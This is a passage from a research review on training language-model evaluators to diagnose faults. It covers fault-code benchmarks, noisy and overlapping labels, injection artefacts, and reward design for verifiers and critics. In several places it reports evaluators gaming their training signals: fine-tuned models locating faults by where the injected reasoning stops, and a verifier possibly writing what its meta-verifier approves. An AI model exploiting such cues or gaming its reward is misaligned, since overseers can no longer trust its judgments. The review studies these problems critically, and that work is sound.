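| RoBERTa-large, repeated refinement | 81.2 | 75.7 | 17.5 |

Fine-tuning raised LLaMA-3's exact-set accuracy by 45 points, far more than sampling error could explain even with only 140 questions. But much of the gain may come from questions without faults. Fu and colleagues found faults in 46.4% of a separate sample of 300 questions. If the test set had the same mix, an evaluator that always answered "no error" would have an exact-set accuracy of 53.6%, the same as the fine-tuned LLaMA-3. The model had learned more than that one answer, because its macro-F1 was 45.3%, and always answering "no error" would score about 6%. RoBERTa-large scored well above what that answer would on both measures.

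The benefit of repeated refinement is less certain. The gain was 13 more correct answers on 140 questions, or about 1.7 standard errors, and the team used the same 140 questions to choose which round of refinement to keep.

More accurate diagnoses also helped with scoring. When LLaMA-3 scored questions without a list of faults, its scores correlated with people's at 0.29. The correlation rose to 0.46 with the trained evaluator's list and to 0.50 with a list written by people.

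### Marking errors in translations and other texts

Translation researchers have long collected lists of several errors per text. In the MQM scheme, professional translators mark each faulty stretch of words and give it a category and a severity. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B on several years of these annotations to list every error in a translation. The fine-tuned model was competitive with XCOMET, a strong encoder that labels the text word by word. A year earlier, language models such as GPT-4o-mini had lagged behind encoders on this task. The test checks where the errors are but ignores their categories and leaves out omissions, so it covers only part of diagnosis.

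Because expert annotations are expensive, Jawade and Wolfe (2026), in *TQLite*, instead trained small models on error lists that a jury of large models agreed on. They report that the trained models judged translations far better than ordinary small models did. They measured accuracy by comparing scores derived from each model's error list with scores from human annotations, so a model could do well while listing the wrong errors if its total was about right. Among the untrained models they tested, Qwen3 did badly because it marked many more errors than the others, much as Xu and Fu's untrained evaluators did.

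Work on unsupported claims often uses RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts, including summaries, in which annotators marked the words that the source documents don't support. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) says that models fine-tuned on its labels detected such claims much better than prompted models did. In *HARPO* (2026), training on the marked words as well as on a verdict for the whole text raised F1 for marking the words from 44.4% to 50.4%. Plain supervised fine-tuning did better than the full method on answers to questions (61.3% against 53.6%).

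Marking the exact words that are wrong remains harder than detecting that a text contains an error. In *SOPO* (2026), a 4B model trained with GRPO had an F1 of 84.0% for deciding whether a text contained an unsupported claim, but only 60.2% for marking the claims.

### What training does for evaluators that score or compare

Training also tends to help evaluators that only choose between answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, a consistency test that needs no human labels. It presents each pair of answers to an evaluator in both orders and counts how often the two verdicts conflict. On the hard version of the test, where one model wrote all the answers, five of six fine-tuned evaluators were more consistent than their base models. M-Prometheus-7B gave conflicting verdicts on 52.8% of pairs, compared with 81.5% for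 its base model.

The exception was JudgeLRM-3B, which did so on 75.7% of pairs, up from 68.7%. The 7B version improved. Feng and colleagues suspect that the training data contained human biases and that the smaller model was more likely to pick them up.

Across thirteen general-purpose models, the less consistent ones tended to make more errors on human-labelled pairs (rank correlation 0.89). Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since an evaluator that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

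In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how long the benefits of training last. They trained three models to pick the correct one of two answers, each with SFT, DPO and both, which produced nine evaluators. On mathematics problems, when all the training answers came from older, weaker models, all nine were less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points, with the smallest gains for SFT alone. Every evaluator was also less accurate on questions it hadn't seen in training.

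Evaluators that name faults could also be less accurate on newer models' output. Every agent in *Aegis* ran on GPT-4o-mini, and all the answers in Xu and colleagues' dataset came from two chatbots, so both studies' test scores measure accuracy only on output from the same sources as the training data.

### What could explain the contrast with *VIABLE*

The table compares each study's main result for a language model after SFT. *VIABLE* doesn't report micro-F1, so its entry is recall on two-fault replies, pooled over the three video collections.

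| | Zhao and colleagues | Kong and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Video frames, question, reply | Log of a team's run | Question, answer, reference answer | Passage, target answer, question |
| Fault codes per output | 1 or 2 of 12 | 2.6 of 14 on average | At most 1 of 15 | Any number of 10 |
| Outputs without faults | None | None | About two-thirds | Probably about half |
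| Training labels | Injected faults | Injected faults | People | Injected faults, then model and human labels |
| Training examples | 10,000 | About 7,100 | 18,806 | Under 3,900 |
| Base model | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3 8B |
| Measure | Recall | Micro-F1 on codes | Micro-F1 on codes | Micro-F1 on codes |
| Before and after (%) | 25.2, 24.6 | 20.2, 27.5 | 52.7, 82.9 | 26.1, 56.8 |
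| Change (points) | −0.6 | +7.3 | +30.2 | +30.7 |

The two gains of about 30 points come from the studies that included many good outputs. An evaluator can learn fairly easily that most outputs are fine, and this alone removes many false alarms. Zhao's and Kong's evaluators could not gain anything this way, so the fairest comparison is between those two studies. Their evaluators' recall of fault codes changed by −0.6 and +7.0 points, which is still a real difference but much smaller than the one between the headline figures.

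The form of the evidence may plausibly explain the remaining difference. Kong's evaluators could read everything the agents wrote, while Zhao's had to get much of the evidence from video. Xu and Fu supplied a reference answer or a source passage, which made the task easier still. But no study varied the form of the evidence alone. *VIABLE* also differs from *Aegis* in its subject, codes and base model, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of video.

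Model size explains less of the difference in results. Kong's 7B and 8B models gained nearly 5 points on codes after SFT, and RoBERTa-large did well in Fu's study although it is far smaller. The number of examples doesn't explain the difference either, since Fu and colleagues used fewer than Zhao and colleagues. Fu's task was probably easier to learn, because a spelling mistake looks much the same in every question, while an omission depends on the scene.

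The training may also have differed. Kong and colleagues updated all the model's parameters over two passes through the data, with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Xu and colleagues also made two passes, but with a learning rate about thirty times as high. Without the same details for *VIABLE*, we can't rule out a poorly chosen setting as a cause.

Both Zhao and Kong injected their faults, so injection alone doesn't prevent an evaluator from learning. But the faults may have differed in how noticeable they were. Zhao's team changed a good reply as little as possible, sometimes by a single word. Kong's team instructed its manipulator to make the whole task fail, and discarded every run in which the task didn't. Such faults may be easier to learn because they are more serious, or because the manipulator left surface cues when it wrote them.

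## Faults in the labels themselves

An evaluator trained on injected faults may learn to recognise traces of the injection instead of the faults, which makes training look more effective than it is. Ambiguous labels can make training look less effective than it is. An output may fit a second fault code as well as the labelled one, and an evaluator that names the second code gets no credit.

### A cue left by the injection

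*Who&When Pro* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 12,326 failed agent runs, each with one injected fault. Its creators replayed the start of a successful run exactly, made the agent err at one step, and let it continue from there. They kept the run only if it then failed. The labels give the step, the agent responsible and the type of fault. Researchers already train on these labels. The training set of *ReCast* (2026), for example, contains 5,006 of the runs.

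Xu and Gao audited 311 runs by ALFAgent, an agent that does household tasks in a text game. Each run has 30 steps, and the agent normally writes a few sentences of reasoning at each one. To inject a fault, the benchmark's creators added an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and resumed the run. The resumed steps have actions but no reasoning. As a result, the faulty step is the last one with reasoning in 310 of the 311 runs, and an evaluator can find the fault by choosing that step. The remaining run has no reasoning.

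The wording of the faulty step is a second cue. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scores each step using only the words in that step. It picked the right step in all 311 runs. Some injected faults are easy to recognise by their wording. When the fault was a loop, the agent's reasoning usually began with "Repetitive loop". In seven runs, the loop was injected at the first step, and the reasoning began with "No prior actions to repeat". Deleting such phrases and retraining the classifier lowered its accuracy only to 98.4%. In smolagents, a system whose reasoning continues to the end of the run, the same kind of classifier found 95.2% of the faults.

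Success with a single step doesn't prove that the injection left a trace. In one run, the agent decides that a CD can substitute for a cellphone, and a careful reader could spot that mistake from the step alone. Xu and Gao acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish plainly stated mistakes from traces of the injection. However, the point where the reasoning stops is unrelated to the mistake.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) distinguishes labels that someone assigns after reading a finished run from labels confirmed by re-running it, as in *Who&When Pro*. Re-running is good evidence that the fault caused the failure, but in ALFAgent it also created the cue.

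### What the fine-tuned evaluators learned

Xu and Gao fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, to name the faulty step. They trained each model twice with different random seeds and tested the four resulting evaluators on tasks not seen in training. Each evaluator scored 99.7% or 100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1.

The researchers then moved the cue without changing the fault. They had DeepSeek V4 Pro write the missing reasoning after the fault, one sentence on the purpose of each action, so that the reasoning continued to step 30. They reviewed 72 of the 6,540 added sentences by hand and found a minor problem in one.

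| Evaluator | Original runs (%) | Reasoning added after the fault (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 58.8 | 54.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, untrained | 57.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 51.4 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 99.7, 99.7 | 64.0, 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 100.0, 99.7 | 2.3, 0.6 |

The fine-tuned evaluators lost 31 to 99 points, while the untrained ones lost at most 9. The new text may itself have caused some of these losses, since the word classifier also lost 9 points even though it can't detect where the reasoning stops. But that effect doesn't explain most of the fine-tuned evaluators' losses.

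Two control conditions suggest that the cause is where the reasoning ends. Xu and Gao first put one generic sentence about the run continuing in each empty field after the fault, and the fine-tuned evaluators' scores fell by 1 to 59 points. They then added the same sentence to every step before the fault, which did not change where the reasoning ended. The two fine-tuned evaluators they tested scored no lower with this change, or when DeepSeek reworded the faulty step.

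The evaluators had not simply learned to choose the last step with reasoning. When the task-related text made step 30 the last such step, at most 26 of an evaluator's 310 correct answers changed to step 30. The answers that became wrong were all steps after the fault, mostly towards the end of the run.

With the added reasoning, the larger model, Qwen3-8B, still scored 17 to 22 points higher after fine-tuning than before. Some of that gain could be real skill at finding faults, but it could also come from the wording cue, since the word classifier still found 91% of the faults in these runs.

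This experiment covers one set of 311 runs, one injection method and two model sizes. Each run has one labelled fault, and the evaluators only had to locate it. When Xu and Gao also asked GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, without fine-tuning, for the type of fault, the models were right in only 30.2% and 26.7% of runs. Xu and Gao did not ask the fine-tuned evaluators for the type. They also did not fine-tune evaluators on *Aegis*, so it remains unclear how much of the improvement there came from similar cues.

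Surface cues cannot explain why training failed to help in *VIABLE*. The training and test replies came from the same injection process, so any cue that Qwen learned in training should have raised its test scores. Either the rewritten replies contained few usable cues, or the training was too weak for the model to learn them.

### Injected and natural faults compared

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, built a dataset, AFTraj, that contains both injected and natural failures. About 65% of the failures are injected. They used the dataset to train an evaluator that watches a run and raises an alarm at the first decisive error. To inject a fault, they replaced a turn in a successful run with a faulty one, let the system continue, and kept the run if it failed. For natural failures, language models proposed which turn caused the failure, and other model calls checked the proposals.

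Xu and Gao compared two trained classifiers with untrained language models on 163 of these failures. One classifier used only the words of the current turn. The other, a linear probe, used Qwen3-8B's internal state after the model had read the run up to that turn. The table shows how often, in percent, each method's first alarm was at the right turn.

| Method | Injected (108) | Natural (55) | All |
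|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, trained | 65.7 | 20.0 | 50.3 |
| Linear probe, trained | 77.8 | 30.9 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 48.1 | 54.5 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, untrained | 63.9 | 54.5 | 60.7 |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 tie overall only because of the mix of injected and natural faults. The classifier leads by 17.6 points on injected faults and trails by 34.5 on natural ones. Both trained classifiers are more than 45 points less accurate on natural faults than on injected ones, even though their training data included natural faults.

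Some of that difference may come from the kind of task. All the coding failures are injected, while most of the natural failures come from open-ended tasks such as web research, which the dataset calls agentic. Among the 68 agentic failures in the test, the word classifier's gap between injected and natural faults shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, and the confidence interval for the smaller gap included zero.

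Xu and Gao therefore ran a separate experiment on 468 agentic failures, training and testing classifiers on one kind of fault at a time. A classifier that used a turn's words found 64.2% of injected faults, while one that used only features such as the turn's position, length and speaker found 44.6%. On natural faults, the classifier that used the words did worse than the one that used only the other features, finding 58.1% compared with 63.1%.

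The natural labels also have weaknesses. A classifier that hardly uses the text can find 63% of natural faults, which suggests that they tend to occur in predictable places. Language models chose these labels, so GPT-4.1's lead on natural faults could partly reflect judgments that it shares with those models.

A step's position is a common cue elsewhere too. In *Who&When Pro*, a rule that always picks the last or second-last step, depending on which works better for the agent system, is right on 51.4% of all text runs. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a study in which always picking the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks.

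### One failure, several codes

Even a real, obvious fault can have no single correct label. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) asked twelve language models to solve mathematics problems in eleven languages, then had Claude Sonnet 5 classify their mistakes. The two main categories were "collapse", where a model notices a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it, and "drift", where a model starts correctly and a later error spreads through the rest of the solution.

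Claude checked each of the 1,546 failures for evidence of each category separately, and found evidence for more than one in 50.1% of them, nearly always collapse and drift. Beesetty's program then gave each failure a single label by testing the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. Collapse was the most common label for all twelve models when the program tested for it first, but testing for drift first made drift the most common label for eleven of them. Across all six possible orders, the share of failures labelled as collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%.

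An evaluator trained on these single labels would have to learn the order of the tests as well as the categories. If it named drift in a solution that had both problems, its answer would be scored as wrong. Keeping every category supported by evidence would avoid this, but only if the evidence were reliable.

In Beesetty's study, Claude's labels for collapse often didn't match people's judgments. Two native speakers of each language independently judged whether wrong answers showed collapse. They agreed with each other fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 on the answers for which both gave a definite judgment, but neither agreed with Claude much more than chance would predict (kappa of at most 0.09). When Beesetty gave Claude the speakers' instructions, which had a narrower definition and an example, its agreement with one of the speakers rose to 0.64. Both people and the model could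 apply the category, but the original prompt had produced labels that people would not recognise.

Some labels were wrong because the problem text contained an error. In the Bengali and Chinese versions of two problems, the translation omitted that some puppies had spots, so the text no longer matched the reference answer. Claude labelled 27 of the 32 answers to these versions as collapse, while the two sets of human reviewers labelled 4 and 8. *VIABLE* could have a similar flaw, since a model wrote the "good" answers for VIA-EgoDex. If one of those answers was already wrong, an evaluator that identified the original fault would lose credit for it.

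### Several places to put the blame

Experts also disagree about which step caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experienced AI developers independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure in 289 runs by teams of agents. Of the steps that at least one developer marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

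In and colleagues attribute this to annotators' different ideas of how the agents should have worked. For instance, one annotator may expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to solve the task with code. Their benchmark, MP-Bench, therefore ranks steps by how many annotators marked them, and scores evaluators on how closely their rankings match. All the language models they tested did much better than random rankings. The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they were by allowing only one answer.

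That conclusion is plausible but goes further than the data. A step that only one annotator marked could reflect a different point of view, or it could be a real fault that the other two overlooked. The longer runs averaged 33 steps, and each annotator spent about 31 minutes per run, so some oversights are likely. MP-Bench also uses a different measure from the earlier benchmarks, which makes the scores hard to compare.

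Canale and Soulis ask a model to replace one action in a failed run, restore the run to that point, and let the agent continue five times with the new action. The model's score is the success rate of these runs minus the success rate when the agent repeats its original action. No correct step is chosen in advance, so any repair that works earns credit, even if an annotator would have blamed a different step. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. Canale and Soulis point out that a working repair does not always identify the original cause. The method also needs a run that can continue, which a single reply to a blind user does not provide.

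### How far the labels could limit *VIABLE*'s scores

Several of the twelve codes in *VIABLE* (Zhao et al.) overlap. A reply that ignores a small warning sign misses a detail (P3), omits evidence (P4) and leaves out a safety warning (A1). A confident guess about a blurred package is both an unjustified inference (C2) and a failure to ask for clarification (A3).

Overlap might also explain why evaluators had so much trouble with contradictions (C3). When two statements in a reply conflict, at least one must be false. The reply in which Claude changed "closes" to "opens again" also gives an object the wrong state (P1) or describes a step that didn't happen (C1). An evaluator that compared the reply with the video could reasonably name P1 or C1 instead of C3.

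Zhao and colleagues' audit of 200 samples gives a rough idea of how much wrong injections could matter. Suppose an evaluator names exactly the faults that are present. Suppose also that each intended fault is present 94.8% of the time, that a reply contains an unintended fault 6.8% of the time, and that these events are independent. On two-fault replies, the evaluator's exact-set accuracy would be

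$$0.948^2 \times (1 - 0.068) \approx 84\%.$$

The paper doesn't specify whether the 200 samples included two-fault replies, where injection may be harder. A more pessimistic estimate uses the unfavourable ends of the 95% intervals, about 91.7% and 10.3%, and assumes each of the two injections can independently add an unintended fault. The ceiling is then about 68%. Qwen's exact-set accuracy was between 2% and 5% on every collection, before and after training, which is too low for wrong injections alone to explain.

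A larger uncertainty is whether another code would describe each fault equally well. The audit's annotators checked only whether the intended fault was present, so their high agreement (a kappa of 0.849) doesn't show that they would have chosen the same codes on their own. *Aegis* (Kong et al.) tested this more directly by having experts classify the main fault in each run without seeing the label.

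Suppose every fault in *VIABLE* fits $m$ codes equally well, and a perfect evaluator picks one of them at random. Its exact-set accuracy would be about $84\%/m^2$. With two suitable codes per fault, that is 21%, which happens to be close to GPT-5.4's 20.6%. For a perfect evaluator to score only 3%, each fault would need more than five equally suitable codes out of twelve, which isn't believable. GPT-5.4's score also shows that the labels allow far higher accuracy than Qwen reached.

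GPT-5.4's result on one-fault replies neither confirms nor rules out this degree of overlap. A perfect evaluator would be right about 95% of the time if it named both suitable codes, and about 47% of the time if it named only one. GPT-5.4 scored 52.6%, but the paper doesn't report how often the model used its second guess.

Even if P3 and P4 overlap, an evaluator could learn from examples which code to expect, provided Claude had different habits when it injected each one. But if Claude wrote the same kind of omission for both, the reply would contain no information about which code Claude had been given, and training couldn't help an evaluator choose between them. Training could still teach the evaluator to notice that something was missing, so overlap doesn't explain why Qwen's recall stayed near 25%.

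A direct test would be to give people the replies and definitions without the labels and ask for every code that fits. If they often named codes missing from the labels, *VIABLE* could accept those codes as correct or merge the definitions.

### Using training to find bad labels

Checking every label by hand takes a lot of work. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used evaluators' mistakes to choose which labels to check. Their benchmark consists of pairs of conversations between a user and an assistant. One conversation in each pair has a single injected flaw, and the evaluator must identify the better conversation, the flawed turn and which of seven types the flaw belongs to.

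The researchers gave each pair a difficulty rating based on the answers of 21 evaluators. In their model, an evaluator with strength $\theta_j$ is right about a pair with difficulty $\theta_q$ with probability

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{\theta_j}{\theta_j + \theta_q}.$$

A pair that even strong evaluators get wrong receives a high rating. The flaw may be subtle, or the label may be wrong.

Tang and colleagues checked 120 randomly chosen pairs themselves. They called a label "noise" if it didn't match the conversations, for example because there was more than one flaw, and "ambiguous" if the only problem was that the flaw had no single clear type. They found 17 pairs with noisy or ambiguous labels, mostly among the hardest pairs.

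They then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, separately on the hardest 20% of pairs, the next 20% and the remaining 60%. They used the same number of pairs and the same settings each time, and tested the resulting models on pairs they had judged clean. Accuracy rose as the training pairs became easier, and the model trained on the easiest group scored more than twice as high as the one trained on the hardest. Based on these results, they removed the hardest 5% of pairs from the published benchmark.

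The fine-tuning result is consistent with bad labels being concentrated among the hardest pairs, but other explanations are possible. A model with four billion parameters may learn little from subtle flaws even when their labels are correct. The test pairs may also have resembled the easiest group, which made up most of the data. Removing the hardest pairs could therefore discard examples of some of the faults that developers most need an evaluator to find.

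The same method could help explain the result in *VIABLE*. Zhao and colleagues have answers from seven evaluators for every diagnosis sample, so they could group the samples by how many evaluators found the fault. They could then fine-tune Qwen on each group and test it on samples with hand-checked labels. If Qwen improved after training on the easier groups, bad or overly difficult examples would be a likely reason for the original result. Otherwise, the more likely cause would be the training settings or what the model can see.

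## Training on explanations and graded rewards instead of bare codes

A correct label can still give an evaluator very little to learn from. The codes P4 and A1, for example, don't show which object the reply about the seating area leaves out or which of its words are dangerous. Other researchers have trained evaluators on marked passages or written explanations, or have rewarded them for faults that a second model could confirm. Some of these evaluators improved a good deal, though often only partly because of the richer supervision.

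### What a code leaves out

| Supervision | For the seating-area reply | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Code | P4, A1 | The types of fault |
| Marked passage | The words "the path is safe", and a box around the seating area in the video | Where to look |
| Written explanation | "The video shows a seating area, but the reply doesn't mention it and calls the path safe." | How the evidence leads to the codes |
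| Checked explanation | The same sentence, with confirmation that the seating area is visible and the reply omits it | Whether the reasons are true |

*VIABLE*'s instructions allow 79 diagnoses, so each label carries at most $\log_2 79 \approx 6.3$ bits, and all 10,000 labels would fit in 8 kilobytes. Labels this short were enough for RoBERTa-large to learn to name faults in quiz questions from fewer than 3,900 labelled examples, but there the evidence was all in a short text. With a video, there are many more possible reasons for the same code. An evaluator that can't find the real reason for the code A1 may instead learn that replies containing the word "safe" often have that label.

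A marked passage rules out most of the wrong reasons, but people find it hard to mark passages consistently. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the errors different people marked in the same translations matched with an F1 of at most 0.51. Small models also struggle to mark their own false statements correctly, so *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), which uses a small model's false statements to train a detector of unsupported claims, rewards the detector for a yes-or-no verdict instead. Even with good markings, a reward based on overlap is coarse because, as *SOPO* points out, one number covers both where a false claim begins and ends and whether it is false at all.

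Injecting faults avoids much of this difficulty. Zhao and colleagues have both the good reply and its faulty rewrite, so comparing them would show which words Claude changed or deleted. This would locate the false assurance and the place where the reply had mentioned the seating area with almost no effort, but it wouldn't show where the seating area is in the video.

### Explanations as training targets

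SFT can train an evaluator to write an explanation $e$ before the codes. The probability of a set of codes then depends on all the explanations it might write:

$$\pi(\text{codes} \mid x) = \sum_e \pi(e \mid x)\,\pi(\text{codes} \mid x, e).$$

An explanation can make the right codes more or less likely, depending on whether it is correct. As with lists of codes, SFT gives the evaluator no practice at recovering from mistakes in its explanations. Also, if the explanation has 60 tokens and the codes have 6, about nine-tenths of the terms in the SFT loss concern the explanation's wording. Explanations can easily be that long. In *CriticGEC* (2026), where a critic learns to locate, explain and correct the errors in Chinese sentences, the sentences average 54 characters and the critiques 72.

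These drawbacks can outweigh the benefit. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) compares fine-tuning on labels alone with fine-tuning on model-written explanations followed by labels. For Qwen3-8B, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.529 with labels alone and 0.297 with explanations first. Putting the same explanations after the label brought performance back to the level of labels alone. In that order, the model predicts the label before it writes the explanation, so the explanation can neither mislead nor guide the prediction.

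Explanations may be more useful for building preference pairs. *Judging the Justification* (2026) takes several judgments that all reach the correct verdict and ranks them by the quality of their reasons. Adding pairs of better and worse reasons to the training data raised scores on two tests of evaluators, by 6.2 points on RM-Bench and 3.5 points on JudgeBench. In fault diagnosis, both answers in such a pair could name P4 and A1, but only the chosen one would mention the seating area. With bare codes, the two answers would be identical, so the pair would provide no training signal for DPO.

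### Rewarding a verifier for issues that exist

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier, an evaluator that lists the issues in a mathematical proof and then scores it. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The team trained the verifier with GRPO. At first, if the experts gave a proof the score $s$ and the verifier gave it $s'$, a correctly formatted analysis earned

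$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

This reward ignores the listed issues. A verifier that gives a flawed proof 0 because of an error that isn't there still earns the full reward. To prevent this, the team had experts grade the verifier's analyses and used the grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier. It checks whether the listed issues exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward then became

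$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}},$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's grade for the analysis. The table applies both rewards to a proof with two fatal gaps, assuming that one real gap is enough to justify a score of 0.

| Analysis | Reward for the score alone | Reward with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Names both gaps, scores 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Names one gap, scores 0 | 1 | 1 |
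| Invents an issue, scores 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Finds no issue, scores 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for validation, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier both supplied the training reward and measured the improvement, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning to write what the meta-verifier tends to approve. The grade is also a poor measure of recall, since an analysis can receive the full reward after finding only one of the two gaps.

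Shao and colleagues found more issues by having the verifier analyse each proof several times. To label new proofs automatically, they had the meta-verifier vote on every analysis that reported an issue. A proof received the lowest score given by any analysis if enough of the analyses with that score passed the vote. If no analysis found a real issue, the proof received a 1. They sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human annotation entirely. A similar procedure could be used to check *VIABLE*'s replies for faults that nobody meant to inject.

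### How much the reasons add to the verdict

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a reward for the verifier's verdict alone with one that also depended on its reasons. Expert annotators analysed each proof to the end, because the first error is often trivial and a later one fatal. During training, another model compared each of the verifier's analyses with the experts', including which errors the verifier had covered. The table shows results, in percent, on 94 proofs that the verifier hadn't trained on. Each of the last three rows adds a step to the row above it.

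| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5 | 67.3 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 |
| More expert-annotated proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 |
| Repaired proofs as valid examples | 81.4 | 77.0 |
| Accept only if eight readings agree | 79.4 | 85.0 |

Rewarding the verdict alone raised the rejection of invalid proofs by 15.7 points, about three-quarters of the total 20.5-point improvement. Rewarding the reasons too added the other 4.8 points, which is fewer than five proofs and could easily be chance. Both rewards also raised the rejection of valid proofs by about 10 points, and the extra annotated proofs, which were mostly invalid, raised it further. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs as valid examples reversed this increase. Good outputs in the training data therefore did far more to prevent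 false alarms than the better reward did, and *VIABLE*'s diagnosis data contains no good outputs.

The verifier tends to miss the same errors every time, so repeated readings helped less than they would have if its mistakes were independent. It missed a fatal error 23% of the time in a single reading, and in 15% of proofs with a fatal error, it missed the error in all eight readings. With independent mistakes, that would happen in fewer than one in 100,000 such proofs.

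These results measure only whether verdicts were correct, and a model can reach a correct verdict for the wrong reasons. On the full benchmark of 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% for reasons that matched the experts' analysis.

### Boxes and explanations for images

The base model in *VIABLE*, Qwen3-VL-8B, can learn from richer rewards on a related task. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained it to decide whether an image matches a prompt. When the image doesn't match, the model either draws a box around the mistake or explains it in words. The reward for a box is based on its overlap with the correct box, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. For explanations, a second model checks whether the meaning matches a reference.

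On ViVerBench, a test of such verdicts, the model scored 65.4% before training, 67.1% after training with boxes and 67.0% after training with explanations. The researchers conclude that boxes are better, but the two are practically equal in accuracy. The boxes' clear advantage is speed, since computing each reward took 0.02 milliseconds instead of 20.

Training the verdict and the box as separate tasks raised the score to 68.0%. With a combined reward, the verifier gets no reward for a good box unless its verdict is also right, so a weak verifier gets little training signal for locating mistakes. The comparison doesn't include a Qwen3-VL-8B trained on verdicts alone, so we can't tell how much of the 2 to 3 point gain came from the boxes.

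An evaluator may look in the right place and still not understand what it sees. Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, tested vision-language models on pictures and captions that are harmful only in combination. At least 87.5% of the models' explanations described the picture and the words adequately, but only 52% to 76% adequately explained why the combination was harmful. Rewarding models for citing the evidence, combining it and reaching a consistent verdict improved results in 81% of tests on unfamiliar datasets, with an average gain of 2.5 points in macro-F1. Judging the seating-area reply requires a similar step, because the evaluator has to see the seating area and realise that it makes "the path is safe" false.

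### Rewarding a critic through the revised answer

Training can also reward a critic, an evaluator that writes comments, for the results when another model follows its advice. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used one model, the actor, to solve mathematics problems. The critic judged each step and commented, and the actor then revised its answer. Nobody had to label the faults, because a program could check the final answers.

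The team first rewarded the critic based only on the revised answer. When the reward depended on whether that answer was right, or on whether it was better than the original, the critic became too cautious. It kept the actor from making right answers wrong but did little to help it correct wrong ones. A reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.2 for leaving a right answer right made the critic too aggressive, so the actor corrected more wrong answers but kept making right ones wrong. Each of these rewards made the critic better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, but worse at recognising the other kind.

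*Critique-RL* therefore splits training into two stages. In stage one, the critic earns 1 for correctly judging whether the original answer is right, and 0 otherwise. Stage two adds a reward when the revised answer is right, keeps the stage-one reward at a weight of 0.2, and penalises the critic for moving too far from its stage-one behaviour. The table shows results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, a set of competition problems. CTRL is an earlier method that rewards the critic only through the revised answer.

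| Critic | Verdicts correct | Revised answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.9 |
| SFT | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| CTRL | 69.3 | 46.1 |
| Stage one only | 78.7 | 45.9 |
| Both stages | 82.8 | 48.6 |
| Both stages, no verdict reward or penalty in stage two | 77.7 | 47.3 |

Stage one of *Critique-RL* used labels of only one bit per answer, yet it raised verdict accuracy by 12 points over SFT on written critiques. This counts against the idea that short labels held Qwen back in *VIABLE*. The critic in *Critique-RL* wrote out its reasoning before each verdict and learned from its own attempts, while Zhao and colleagues trained their evaluator to give bare codes. But reasoning and reinforcement learning don't always help. In *Aegis*, GRPO with partial credit for each agent and code hardly changed a reasoning evaluator's scores on injected faults.

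The task was also simpler than listing faults. Xi and colleagues measured whether the critic detected a wrong answer and whether the actor then corrected it. A critic could do well on both by finding one of several errors, as long as the actor fixed the others while revising.

### Finding more bugs and inventing more bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI studied the balance between caution and aggression in code review in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score highly on it.

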